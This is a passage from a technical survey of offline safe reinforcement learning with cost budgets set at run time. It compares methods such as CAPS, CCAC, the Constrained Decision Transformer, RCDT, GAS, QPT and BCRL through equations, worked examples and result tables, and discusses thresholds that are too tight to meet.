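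Chemingui and colleagues also tried critics that predict the reward and cost of following each head for the rest of the episode. Using these predictions in the filter made CAPS too cautious. They attribute this to estimation errors, which matter more in the filter because it needs accurate cost values, while choosing among the remaining actions only requires ranking them correctly. But the change would make the filter stricter even without errors. With a budget of 20, the filter would reject a reward head that has a cost of 60 over a full episode, even though taking one step with that head and then acting cautiously might have a cost of only 1.

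### Switching compared with a conditioned policy

CAPS uses the threshold only in a comparison with Q_c, so it doesn't need to generalize across thresholds and needs no data at a new value, even if the threshold changes during an episode. A conditioned policy such as CCAC's has to interpolate at budgets that are rare in the data.

CAPS can't save its budget for a better opportunity. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and two chances to spend it, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 10. Q_r estimates the total reward as if the agent will ignore cost from then on, so its estimate is 11 for taking the first chance and 10 for skipping it. Taking the first chance also passes the filter, since the agent could stay within budget by skipping the second. CAPS therefore takes the first chance, has nothing left for the second, and earns 1 instead of 10. Adding heads doesn't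 help, because the same Q_r still chooses among them. A reward critic that takes b as an input can learn that spending the budget on the first chance rules out the second, and so estimate 1 for taking the first chance and 10 for skipping it.

The published results don't settle which approach is better in practice, because they use different cost budgets and reward scales. On Ball-Circle, CCAC had a reward of 0.87 with a budget of 5, measured against recorded trajectories within that budget. The IQL version of CAPS had a reward of 0.69, averaged over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 and measured on DSRL's scale, which is based on all recorded returns.

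## Sequence models conditioned on remaining cost

CCAC and CAPS both rely on a learned cost critic, so the critic's errors affect how the agent uses its budget. Sequence models can work without one. They learn to predict the next action in a recorded trajectory from the steps before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. The Decision Transformer (2021), which popularized this approach, also gives the model the reward-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the trajectory. After training, the user sets a high target total, and the model predicts the actions that led to such totals in the data. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost-to-go, so the user can set targets for both reward and cost.

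### How the Constrained Decision Transformer works

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each of the last K steps, it takes in a reward target g, a remaining budget b, a state and an action. It outputs a normal distribution over the next action. During training, g and b are the recorded trajectory's actual reward-to-go and cost-to-go, and the loss makes the recorded action more probable. A small bonus for randomness helps prevent overfitting.

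At run time, the agent does the following:

1. Set g to the total reward the user wants and b to the threshold d.
2. Draw an action from the predicted distribution.
3. Subtract the reward received from g and the cost incurred from b, and return to step 2.

With g = 80 and b = 10, a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 leaves targets of 78 and 9.

CDT updates the budget the same way as CCAC, but it has no Bellman equation or multiplier. Its labels are plain sums of recorded costs, so they are on the same scale as an undiscounted threshold. Training also never uses predictions for actions missing from the data.

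CDT is poor at stitching together parts of different trajectories, which CCAC does through its Bellman update. If one trajectory costs 0 and then 20, and another that crosses it midway costs 20 and then 0, joining the two zero-cost halves would give a trajectory with a total cost of 0. But both original trajectories start with a label of 20, so CDT has no example of how to begin with a budget of 0.

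### When the two targets conflict

The user has to choose g as well as d, and the two may be incompatible. Suppose the best recorded trajectory with a cost of at most 10 earns 60, and every trajectory that earns 90 costs at least 40. If the user asks for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, the original data don't determine whether the model will exceed the budget in pursuit of the reward or stay within the budget and earn less.

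Liu and colleagues resolve this by adding examples of impossible requests to the dataset:

1. Draw a threshold d at random from the range of recorded costs.
2. Draw a reward target g above the highest recorded reward at that cost.
3. Find the recorded trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost at most d.
4. Copy it with the same states and actions, but raise its labels so that they start at g and d.

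In the example, if the trajectory that earns 60 has a cost of 8, the copy for a request of reward 90 and cost 10 has 30 added to every reward label and 2 to every cost label. The model then learns to answer this impossible request with the best safe behavior in the data. A trajectory can have a low cost by luck, so Liu and colleagues sample from several trajectories near the best one and remove outliers.

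They also propose measuring how hard a threshold d is for a given dataset by subtracting the highest reward among trajectories that cost at least d from the highest reward among those that cost at most d. If the result is large and positive, the most rewarding behavior in the dataset is already safe, and an ordinary offline algorithm may be enough. Lowering d can't raise the best safe reward or lower the best unsafe one, so a dataset never gets easier as the threshold gets stricter.

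The first experiment used five Run and Circle tasks with a threshold of 10. Each figure below is an average over three seeds and 20 episodes per seed, with reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward | Normalized cost | Tasks over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without added examples | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT with a single predicted action instead of a distribution | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 of 5 |
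| CDT without the randomness bonus | 82.5 | 0.74 | 1 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

Adding a cost target to the Decision Transformer did not make it safe. The added examples and the predicted distribution both mattered, although the two averages above 4 are due in large part to one task, Car-Run, where those versions exceeded the limit by factors of 12 and 18. Imitating only safe trajectories was also safe, but it earned less reward on every task and needs new training for each threshold.

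In a separate test, Liu and colleagues fixed the cost target and raised the reward target. With the added examples, CDT's reward rose and then leveled off while its cost stayed within the limit. Without them, the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit.

### Tests at different thresholds

To test adaptation, Liu and colleagues compared CDT with behavior cloning conditioned on the threshold, a policy that imitates the data and takes the state and the trajectory's total cost as inputs. They held the reward target fixed and varied the cost target.

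Within the range of recorded costs, the cloned policy adapted somewhat. Above that range, its cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward fell on the other tasks. CDT's cost rose with the target but stayed below it, and leveled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. Liu and colleagues call this safe extrapolation, but a very loose threshold is an easy test because a policy that stops changing will satisfy it. A threshold below the costs in the data would be a harder test.

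The comparison also doesn't show which feature of CDT is responsible for the difference, because the cloned policy receives only the state and a constant threshold, while CDT has the remaining budget, a reward target, recent history and the added examples.

### Matching a target and respecting a limit

A threshold is a ceiling, but CDT's training treats the cost target as a number to reach. With unlimited data and a perfect network, its policy would be

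π(a|s,g,b) = π_data(a|s) · P(g,b|s,a) / P(g,b|s),

where π_data is the mix of policies that produced the data and P(g,b|s,a) is the probability that a recorded trajectory ends up with exactly reward g and cost b after action a.

Suppose the data contain a slow action 80% of the time in some state and a fast one 20% of the time. The requested totals follow 10% of the slow actions and 60% of the fast ones, so they occur in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of cases. The fast action accounts for 12 of those 20 percentage points, so CDT picks it 60% of the time. The formula measures how often each action led to the requested totals, without comparing which action is better.

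This has three practical consequences:

- If the user sets g too low, the policy aims for that low reward even when the budget allows more.
- If trajectories with a cost of 3 earn as much as those with a cost of 10, a request for 10 still favors the costlier ones.
- If the requested pair never occurs in the data, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. The network will still output an action, but only by extrapolation.

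CDT's added examples address the last problem at the level of whole trajectories. They do little about the other two because they only cover reward targets above what the data contain.

### The coverage bound

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how far the totals that a CDT policy achieves can be from the totals the user requests. Besides unlimited data and a perfect network, they assume:

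- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded behavior produces exactly the requested reward and cost with probability at least α, where α is positive.
- **Near determinism.** At each step, the reward, the cost and the next state are fixed by the current state and action, except with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The targets fall by exactly the reward and cost of each step, as in CDT's run-time rule.

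For episodes of H steps, they conclude that

g − J_r(π) ≤ Cε(1/α + 2)H² and d − J_c(π) ≤ Cε(1/α + 2)H²,

where C is a constant. Their proof for reward gives C = 1 if no single reward exceeds 1 in size.

The proof compares the real environment with one that has no randomness. An episode contains a surprise with probability at most εH, and a surprise can change the total by about H, which gives a gap of εH². The factor 1/α comes from conditioning on a rare outcome. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and ε is 0.00001, so about one episode in 500 contains a surprise. If the requested totals occur in 1% of the data, lucky episodes could make up as much as a fifth of the examples that CDT imitates for that request, and imitating them does not reproduce their luck.

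With these values of H and ε, and C = 1, the bound is:

| Share of data with the requested totals (α) | Largest possible gap |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 40.8 |
| 0.1% | 400.8 |

With a threshold of 20, a gap of 1.6 is tolerable but a gap of 40.8 is not. The last figure is meaningless because a 200-step total can't be off by more than about 200.

Bai and colleagues conclude that asking for high reward and low cost is unreliable when safe, rewarding trajectories are scarce. This is plausible, but their theorem only partly supports it. As printed, the cost inequality limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, whereas a safety guarantee has to limit how far the actual cost can rise above it. The argument uses the absolute size of the errors, so a bound in the other direction should follow in the same way, but the theorem doesn't include one.

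In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and so is the bound for any positive α. The benchmark robots move in simulated physics with little randomness, so their violations probably have more to do with factors the theorem leaves out, namely finite data, imperfect networks and requests that don't appear in the data. With continuous rewards, α is usually zero, because even a well-covered region of the data has almost no chance of containing one exact total. The theorem is more useful for explaining why randomness causes more trouble for rare requests than for calculating a margin of safety.

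### Adding critics to the training loss

Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, keeps CDT's inputs and run-time rule and changes the training loss in three ways. It minimizes

−Σ W_τ log π(a|s,g,b,history) − η E[Q_r(s,a)] + λ E[Q_c(s,a)].

The trajectory weight W_τ grows exponentially with reward and falls as cost rises past a reference level. For example, if the reference is 10 and the cost factor is the logistic function of 0.2 × (10 − cost), trajectories with costs of 0, 10 and 30 have factors of about 0.88, 0.5 and 0.02. The second term, scaled by η, rewards actions that a learned critic rates highly. The third term penalizes predicted cost, and λ follows the usual Lagrangian update, with a reference threshold in place of the user's.

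RCDT uses critics, which CDT does not need, to directly favor more reward and less cost. But this preference is not tied to the user's threshold. Bai and colleagues set the reference threshold in the λ update to 10 in all experiments and call it a training-time reference, not a limit. DSRL's test thresholds go up to 80, so the penalty pushes toward caution even when the user allows eight times that cost.

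They tested one policy per task on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, with five seeds. Averaged over three thresholds, RCDT's cost exceeded the limit on 5 tasks and CDT's on 11. RCDT's average reward was higher in all three task families, most clearly in the driving simulator MetaDrive. On the four untested tasks, in which robots press buttons, CDT's cost was five to seven times the limit in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, discussed below.

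Bai and colleagues report only averages over the three thresholds, so their results don't show whether RCDT's cost follows the threshold the user requests. On the Walker2d running task, its average cost was 1% of the threshold.

The ablation covers three running tasks on which CDT was already well within the limit. On the one-legged Hopper, for example, adding the weights and the reward critic raised CDT's reward from 0.61 to 0.80 and its cost from 0.22 to 0.54 of the threshold. Adding the cost penalty then lowered the cost to 0.45 with no loss of reward. These results show that the additions let the policy use more of its budget, but not that the penalty prevents violations on tasks where CDT exceeds the limit.

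A more direct test of coverage removed trajectories from the data of five running tasks. Some versions kept only the 60% to 80% of trajectories with the lowest reward, and others kept only the two extremes of the reward range. RCDT stayed within the limit on all 30 reduced datasets, and CDT on 28. RCDT often got more reward, but with the lowest-reward 60% of the swimming robot's data, it got 0.43 and CDT got 0.63. These tests reduce the coverage of reward, and their speed-limit tasks are comparatively easy to do safely, so they provide little evidence about data with little low-cost behavior.

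### Replacing impossible targets with attainable ones

RCDT still passes the user's reward target straight to the policy, whereas Goal-Assisted Stitching (*GAS*; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first estimates what the data can support. GAS also replaces the transformer with a simple feedforward network. On Car-Circle, Liu, Li and colleagues found that CDT did about as well with a memory of one step as with ten. One task isn't much evidence, but the result fits the theory of budget tracking, in which the state and the remaining budget are enough to choose an action.

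Suppose that from a certain state, the recorded trajectories earn a reward of 80 at a cost of 30, 55 at a cost of 9, and 40 at a cost of 4. The user asks for a reward of 80 with a budget of 10. CDT receives this pair unchanged. GAS uses one learned function to estimate the best reward-to-go within the budget, here close to 55, and another to estimate the cost that goes with it, here about 9. Its policy receives these estimates along with the original request.

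Four steps in training make this possible:

1. **Shorter segments.** Each recorded step gets labels for every possible stopping point, not only the end of the trajectory. The first step of a 100-step trajectory therefore has 100 pairs of labels. Good segments of bad trajectories become usable examples.
2. **Relaxed budgets.** GAS replaces a segment's cost label with a random number between its actual cost and the highest cost in the data. A segment that cost 5 thus serves as an example for budgets of 5, 10 or 40, which makes the cost target a ceiling. The reward label also varies a little in both directions.
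3. **Expectile regression.** The estimate of the best reward is an expectile, as in implicit Q-learning, so one lucky segment doesn't determine it.
4. **Weighted imitation.** The policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than the estimate. Actions count for nothing if the estimated cost exceeds the budget.

GAS also samples the highest-reward steps at each cost level more often, because most of the data have both low reward and low cost.

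Liu, Li and colleagues compared GAS with eight methods on 12 DSRL tasks, using five seeds. They set thresholds as percentages of each task's highest cost. At strict thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, GAS's average cost was within the limit on all 12 tasks, while CDT's was on only 4. On Drone-Circle, however, GAS had a normalized cost of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some results were probably over the limit. At loose thresholds of 70% to 90%, both methods were safe on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, and GAS earned a reward of 0.86 against CDT's 0.80 by using more of the allowed cost.

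They also varied the threshold from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. GAS's cost stayed below each threshold, and its reward rose steadily as the threshold increased. CDT's violations were mostly at thresholds below 30%, and it was too cautious at high ones. Results at each threshold are better evidence of adjustability than an average over thresholds.

CCAC's reported results differ depending on who ran the tests. It stayed within the budget on all nine tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests, but in the GAS experiments its average normalized cost at strict thresholds was 1.31 on the BulletSafetyGym tasks and 3.65 on Ball-Run. The budgets and settings differ, so neither result refutes the other.

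### Checking actions at run time

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces QPT, which uses critics both in training and at run time. Training combines CDT's added examples, an imitation loss, a bonus for high Q_r and a penalty for high Q_c. The designer chooses constant weights for the bonus and penalty, which are scaled to the typical size of each critic's predictions.

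At run time, QPT does the following at each step:

1. Make several copies of the request, with the same remaining budget and slightly different reward targets.
2. Have the transformer propose an action for each copy.
3. Keep the actions whose predicted cost Q_c(s,a) is at most the remaining budget.
4. Take the one with the highest Q_r(s,a).

This makes the user's choice of g less important, since the critics select among several values. The last two steps are also the core of CAPS, but CAPS selects among separate policies, while QPT selects among the outputs of one conditioned policy.

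QPT's cost check may be too loose for two reasons. First, QPT trains two cost critics and builds their training target from the lower of the two predictions. This counters overestimation, which helps when predicting reward but makes underestimating cost more likely. Q-Barrier takes the highest prediction for that reason. Second, the critics' predictions and the budget labels may be on different scales. The cost critic discounts future costs, while the paper defines the labels as plain sums in one place and as discounted sums in another. If the labels are plain sums, the check is too loose.

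Hu and colleagues tested QPT on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, and its normalized cost was below 1 on every one. CDT exceeded the limit on 15, nearly all of them in SafetyGymnasium. However, they used the evaluation results to choose which configuration to report, picking the one with the highest reward among those with a cost below the limit. This doesn't obviously favor QPT, since they applied the same rule to every method, but it makes QPT's result on all 38 tasks less impressive. A configuration may score just under the limit partly by chance, and QPT's normalized cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 tasks. New evaluation episodes would probably put a few of these above 1.

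Some of the safe policies also did poorly at the task. On the two tasks where a car presses buttons, QPT's rewards were −0.15 and −0.33, on a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded return. CDT earned 0.16 and 0.08 on these tasks but incurred about five and six times the allowed cost.

The ablation on Hopper separates the components:

| Version | Reward | Normalized cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer only | 0.04 | 1.49 |
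| With added examples | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| With added examples and reward critic | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With added examples and cost critic | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| With added examples and both critics | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| With the run-time choice as well | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Training with only the reward critic pushes the policy toward the cost limit, while using only the cost critic pushes it away from the task. With both critics in the loss, choosing among proposals at run time raised reward by about a quarter and slightly lowered cost.

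Hu and colleagues also varied the cost target. CDT and QPT both earned more reward at higher cost targets. In two button tasks, CDT earned more than QPT by exceeding the cost target. They adjusted the reward target along with the cost target, so these results don't isolate the effect of the cost target.

Their theory builds on a coverage argument like Bai and colleagues' and does state a cost bound in the direction that matters for safety. But it requires coverage of the reward target and the cost target separately. If half the trajectories earn a reward of 80 and the other half have a cost below 10, both targets are well covered even if no trajectory achieves both. The user's request depends on joint coverage, which Bai and colleagues require.

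### Comparisons with CDT

Each of the three 2026 papers reports an improvement over CDT, and none compares its method with those of the other two. The table gives the average reward and normalized cost for each family of tasks. The reward scales differ between papers, so only the two results within a row are comparable.

| Method | Tasks | Thresholds | CDT: reward, cost | New method: reward, cost |
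| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCDT | 17 SafetyGymnasium | 20, 40, 80 | 0.55, 1.09 | 0.59, 0.95 |
| RCDT | 8 BulletSafetyGym | 10, 20, 40 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.63, 0.68 |
| RCDT | 9 MetaDrive | 10, 20, 40 | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| GAS | 8 BulletSafetyGym | 10–30% of highest cost | 0.67, 1.12 | 0.66, 0.67 |
| GAS | 8 BulletSafetyGym | 70–90% of highest cost | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| QPT | 21 SafetyGymnasium | 10 | 0.51, 2.73 | 0.42, 0.69 |
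| QPT | 8 BulletSafetyGym | 10 | 0.61, 0.95 | 0.62, 0.60 |
| QPT | 9 MetaDrive | 10 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.84 |

Each group ran CDT itself, and the results vary. On the driving task with medium difficulty and dense traffic, CDT earned a reward of 0.82 at 2.51 times the cost limit in Bai and colleagues' runs, but 0.25 at a tenth of the limit in Hu and colleagues' runs. Differences in thresholds and in the rules for choosing a configuration explain some of this, but such a large difference in the baseline makes a gain of a few hundredths hard to interpret. Larger improvements stand out, such as GAS's lower cost at strict thresholds for about the same reward, and the much higher driving rewards of RCDT and QPT.

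### Several budgets at once

The results above all concern a single cost, but a delivery robot might have separate limits on collisions, energy and time spent in restricted areas. A sequence model can easily take a remaining budget for each limit, and Liu and colleagues note that CDT extends directly to several constraints. Bai and colleagues say their proof does too.

Coverage is much harder to achieve with several budgets, however. Suppose that one trajectory in ten matches the user's reward target, that one in ten matches each budget, and that the matches are independent. Then 1% of the data match the whole request with one budget, and 0.01% match it with three. In the numerical example above, the bound at 0.01% is about 4,000 for an episode of 200 steps, which provides no guarantee. The shortage is less severe when costs tend to rise and fall together, and worse when they trade off against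 each other. For example, a trajectory that avoids restricted areas may take a longer route and use more energy.

The training data can therefore include every individual budget many times and still lack some combinations of budgets. Treating each budget as a ceiling, as GAS does with one, should help, because a trajectory can then serve as an example for every combination of budgets that it stays within. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a concurrent method, COPDT, that generates the reward target from the cost targets instead of asking the user for it, and is designed for several constraints and tasks. The user then can't set a reward target that conflicts with the budgets, though the budgets can still conflict with one another.

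## Budgets too tight to satisfy

The environment can also make a budget impossible to meet. Suppose a ship incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within 555 meters of another vessel. If it starts 400 meters from a neighbor and needs three steps to get clear, no policy can bring its total cost below 3, so a threshold of 2 cannot be met.

The minimum attainable cost of a state is the lowest expected future cost that any policy can reach from it:

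V_c*(s) = min over π of E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t)], starting from s_0 = s.

After a particular first action, it is

Q_c*(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_c*(s′),

and V_c*(s) is the smallest Q_c*(s,a) among the available actions. Neither quantity depends on the reward or on the user's threshold.

Under an expected-cost constraint, a threshold d is feasible if the average of V_c* over the starting states is at most d. If half of the voyages start beside a neighbor and half in open water, the average minimum is 1.5. A threshold of 2 is then feasible, although every voyage that starts beside a neighbor exceeds it. Under a per-episode constraint, low-cost voyages can't offset high-cost ones, so the threshold has to cover the worst outcome from the worst start, which here means at least 3.

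An episode can also become infeasible after it starts. Once the remaining budget b falls below V_c*(s), even the safest policy has an expected cost above b.

Thresholds just above the minimum are feasible but still cause trouble. The bound on λ from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues divides by the gap between d and the cost of a safe policy, so it grows without limit as d approaches the minimum. Most theory avoids this case by assuming that some policy is strictly safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) makes this assumption too. Its stronger guarantee, that with high probability no violations occur during learning, also requires the agent to know such a policy and its cost in advance. Knowing a policy's cost also proves that every threshold at or above that cost is feasible.

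### Three causes of a violation

A policy given a cost threshold of 5 may incur a cost of 12 for several reasons. If no policy can reach 5, the remedy is to raise the threshold. If one can, but the dataset lacks the behavior the agent would need to learn it, the remedy is to collect more cautious data. If the data are good enough but the trained network acts much the same at a threshold of 5 as at 20, the remedy is to change the training.

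A designer with a simulator can train a policy to minimize cost alone. If the policy's cost stays well above 5, that threshold is probably impossible to meet, although failing to find a policy that meets it doesn't prove that none exists. To check the data, the designer can train a specialist policy on the same records for only the threshold of 5. If the specialist meets the threshold, the threshold is feasible and the data are sufficient.

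Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, although their aim was to test their own specialist, O3SRL. It runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), while a bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses λ from five values between 0 and 5, learning by trial which works best. They tested it on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a threshold of 5 and three seeds.

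| Method | Threshold at run time or in training | Tasks over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Run time | 6 of 8 |
| CCAC | Run time | 4 of 8 |
| CAPS | Run time | 2 of 8 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | Training | 7 of 8 |
| O3SRL | Training | 0 of 8 |

So the threshold was feasible on all eight tasks, and the data were sufficient. The imitation result suggests that copying the compliant trajectories was not enough and an agent had to use its critics to piece together safe behavior.

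O3SRL's one weak result was on Drone-Run, where its normalized cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Those figures are consistent with two seeds with no cost and one at about twice the limit. CDT's cost on the same task was 0.07, so the data did allow a policy to stay within the limit.

The remaining violations come from the adjustable methods, but not all of them come from ignoring a low threshold. CAPS doesn't feed the threshold to a network, so its two failures probably come from its critics or its policies. On Car-Run, CCAC's cost was about 25 times the limit and its reward was 1.82, far above the best recorded return, which looks more like unstable training than a network responding to a limit of 5 as if it were 20. A plot of cost against the threshold d would show which policies ignore it, because their cost would stay flat as d falls.

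The test works in only one direction, because a specialist can exceed a limit that another method meets. In a further experiment on seven SafetyGymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, the specialist O3SRL exceeded the limit on PointCircle1 with a normalized cost of 1.31, while CAPS met it with 0.94. A designer who looked only at O3SRL would have wrongly blamed the threshold or the data.

### What each design does with an impossible request

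For each threshold, CCPO computes a target action distribution, which Yao and colleagues define as the best distribution that satisfies the constraint. If no distribution can meet the threshold, this step has no solution. The function minimized to find λ then has a negative slope everywhere, because the slope is the threshold d minus the predicted cost. The minimization therefore raises λ without limit, and the result depends on where the numerical solver stops. If it stops at a large λ, the target is close to the lowest-cost distribution available, which is reasonable, but the equations don't guarantee it.

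The same problem can arise at a feasible threshold, because the KL limit ξ keeps each target close to the old policy. Suppose the robot with three options on each trip currently picks waiting, the side street and the main road equally often, for an expected cost of 1.67. With ξ = 0.1, one update can lower the expected cost only to about 0.95. The update therefore has no solution for a threshold of 0.5, although the robot could meet that threshold after a few more updates by splitting its trips between waiting and the side street.

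In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier keeps growing when the budget cannot be met. *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which gives every state its own multiplier λ(s), proves that λ(s) goes to infinity in infeasible states. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning a car's motion, uses the multiplier to judge whether a state is safe. Zero means the state is safe, a positive finite value means it lies on the boundary, and infinity means it is infeasible.

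In practice, the designer has to pick a cutoff above which the multiplier counts as infinite. In the robot example, the correct multiplier is 6 at any threshold between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 5 would label these feasible thresholds as impossible.

A growing multiplier also eventually outweighs the reward in the objective. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that training inevitably includes some infeasible starting states, where λ(s) grows until the reward no longer counts, and suggests a large upper limit on λ to prevent divergence. With a single multiplier for all states, the infeasible states also affect what the policy learns in the others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual result as a policy that is too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones. An adjustable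 policy that shares one multiplier across thresholds should have a similar problem, since episodes at an impossible threshold raise λ for every other threshold.

If the cap on λ is too low, however, a threshold that can be met may look impossible. In O3SRL's experiments on Drone-Circle, the cost was 13 times the limit with a cap of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10.

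With Sauté RL, every episode at an impossible budget ends in the penalty state, where the agent has no further reason to avoid cost. CDT and CCAC don't indicate that a budget is impossible, because their networks return an action for any number the user enters. CDT's added examples don't help when the threshold is below the lowest recorded cost, since there is no trajectory within the threshold to copy. The published pseudocode for BFTQ handles impossible budgets worst, because it selects the highest-reward action when every action exceeds the budget.

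### Refusing the request or minimizing cost

An agent with an estimate of V_c* can compare it with d before it starts. If the threshold is too low, the agent can decline and report the lowest threshold it could meet. McMahan and Zhu's exact planner does something similar when it reports that a problem is infeasible. An offline critic's estimate is stricter than the true minimum because it is based only on recorded behavior. An agent using that estimate would also refuse thresholds that some unrecorded policy could meet, which seems right if the agent has no way to learn that policy.

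Refusing a budget only works before the episode starts. A ship in the middle of a strait must still act, and the usual fallback is to take the action with the lowest Q_c. CAPS does this when no action fits the budget. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds cost minimization into the training objective. In infeasible states, the policy minimizes total future cost and re-enters the feasible set if it can. In feasible states, it maximizes reward while staying in the set.

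When no policy can meet the threshold, minimizing cost may not be what the user wants. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the minimum-cost policy has a cost of 3 and earns no reward, while another policy has a cost of 3.2 and earns a reward of 50. The constrained problem doesn't rank these two because both violate the threshold, but capping the multiplier λ does. With a cap of 10, the agent accepts 0.2 more cost for any reward gain above 2, so it takes the second policy. Whichever policy it takes, the agent should tell the user that it is over the threshold, because the user would otherwise have no reason to suspect it.

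### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar base their method, BCRL, on the minimum attainable cost. Its name comes from reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. Earlier reachability methods mostly treat any violation as a failure, whereas BCRL checks whether a given budget is enough. A state s is safe for budget b if V_c*(s) ≤ b, and an action is safe if Q_c*(s,a) ≤ b. Every safe state has at least one safe action, the one with the lowest Q_c*.

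Training uses only recorded data and has three parts:

1. Learn critics for V_c* and Q_c* and ignore the reward. The implementation uses implicit Q-learning, with the expectile set to favor low costs instead of high rewards.
2. For each recorded transition, draw a budget b uniformly between Q_c*(s,a) and the largest meaningful discounted threshold, c_max/(1 − γ), and calculate the next budget b′.
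3. Run an ordinary offline algorithm that maximizes reward, with (s,b) and (s′,b′) as the states.

An action with a minimum future cost of 8 appears in training only with budgets of 8 or more, never with a budget of 5. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the training data, so it learns to avoid that action when the budget is 5. Brahmanage and Kumar found that they needed no extra penalty. Every transition can be used for training, because each is acceptable at some budget.

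BCRL has no multiplier, and its cost critic doesn't depend on the policy that maximizes reward, so the two don't keep adjusting to each other during training. BCRL uses the same safety test as CAPS, but its reward critic takes the budget b as an input. BCRL can therefore learn to save the budget for when using it would earn more reward, which CAPS can't.

Uniform sampling gives little practice at strict budgets. At run time, BCRL converts the undiscounted allowance into a discounted budget by assuming that the cost will be spread evenly over the remaining steps:

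b = (d − C)/(H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t))/(1 − γ),

where C is the cost so far and H is the episode length. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 20 becomes a starting budget of 2, and a threshold of 80 becomes 8. With c_max = 1, the training budgets go up to 100, so at most about 2% of them are at or below 2.

### Dividing a budget when outcomes are random

Subtracting incurred costs from the budget works if the environment is deterministic. It can fail in a random environment under an expected-cost constraint, even with perfect critics, which is why CAPS can exceed its limit.

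Suppose there is no discounting and the budget b is 1. An action has no immediate cost, but it leads with equal probability to a state with an unavoidable cost of 2 or to one with no unavoidable cost. Its minimum expected cost is 1, so it fits the budget. Whether the agent can still meet the budget in the next state depends on how it updates b.

| | Bad branch | Good branch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
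| Minimum attainable cost | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Budget after subtracting actual costs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget under BCRL's update | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With subtraction, the agent has a budget of 1 in both branches. It cannot meet that budget in the bad branch, where it incurs a cost of 2, and it may incur a cost of 1 in the good branch, so the expected total can reach 1.5. BCRL assigns the required budget of 2 to the bad branch and 0 to the good branch, so the expected total is 1.

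The general update is

b_{t+1} = V_c*(s_{t+1}) + (b_t − Q_c*(s_t,a_t))/γ.

The difference b_t − Q_c*(s_t,a_t) is the spare budget, the part that the agent doesn't need even for its most cautious continuation. Each possible next state receives its own minimum plus the same spare amount. With a budget of 1.5 in the example, the spare amount is 0.5 and the two branches receive 2.5 and 0.5. The starting budget follows the same idea:

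b_0 = V_c*(s_0) + d − E[V_c*(s)],

where the expectation is over starting states. In the ship example with d = 2, a crowded voyage starts with 3.5 and an open one with 0.5. If the environment is deterministic, Q_c* equals c + γV_c* and the update reduces to plain subtraction.

### The theorem

Brahmanage and Kumar's theorem has one assumption about the request, which is that d is at least E[V_c*(s)] over the starting states. Any policy that takes only safe actions then has three properties:

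- It never reaches a state where V_c*(s) exceeds b.
- From any safe state s with budget b, its expected future cost is at most b.
- Its expected total cost from the start is at most d.

The proof rests on a single cancellation. The cost of a step plus the discounted average of the next budgets is

c + γE[V_c*(s′)] + b − Q_c*(s,a) = b,

because the first two terms add up to Q_c*(s,a). The budget therefore pays exactly for the current step and the average future. Boutilier and Lu impose the same condition when they assign budgets to next states, except that they allow some of the budget to go unused.

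The guarantee covers only expected cost. In the example, half of the episodes have a cost of 2, twice the threshold, and the policy still satisfies the constraint.

If the starting budget d is below the minimum, the agent may have no safe action. When the model is known and the problem is small, BCRL divides the budget into bins and solves for the best policy by linear programming. In that version, the agent takes the action with the lowest Q_c* whenever it is outside the safe set. The published run-time procedure for the learned version does not include this rule. Its network was never trained on budgets below Q_c*(s,a), so it has to extrapolate when given an infeasible one.

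### What the restriction gives up

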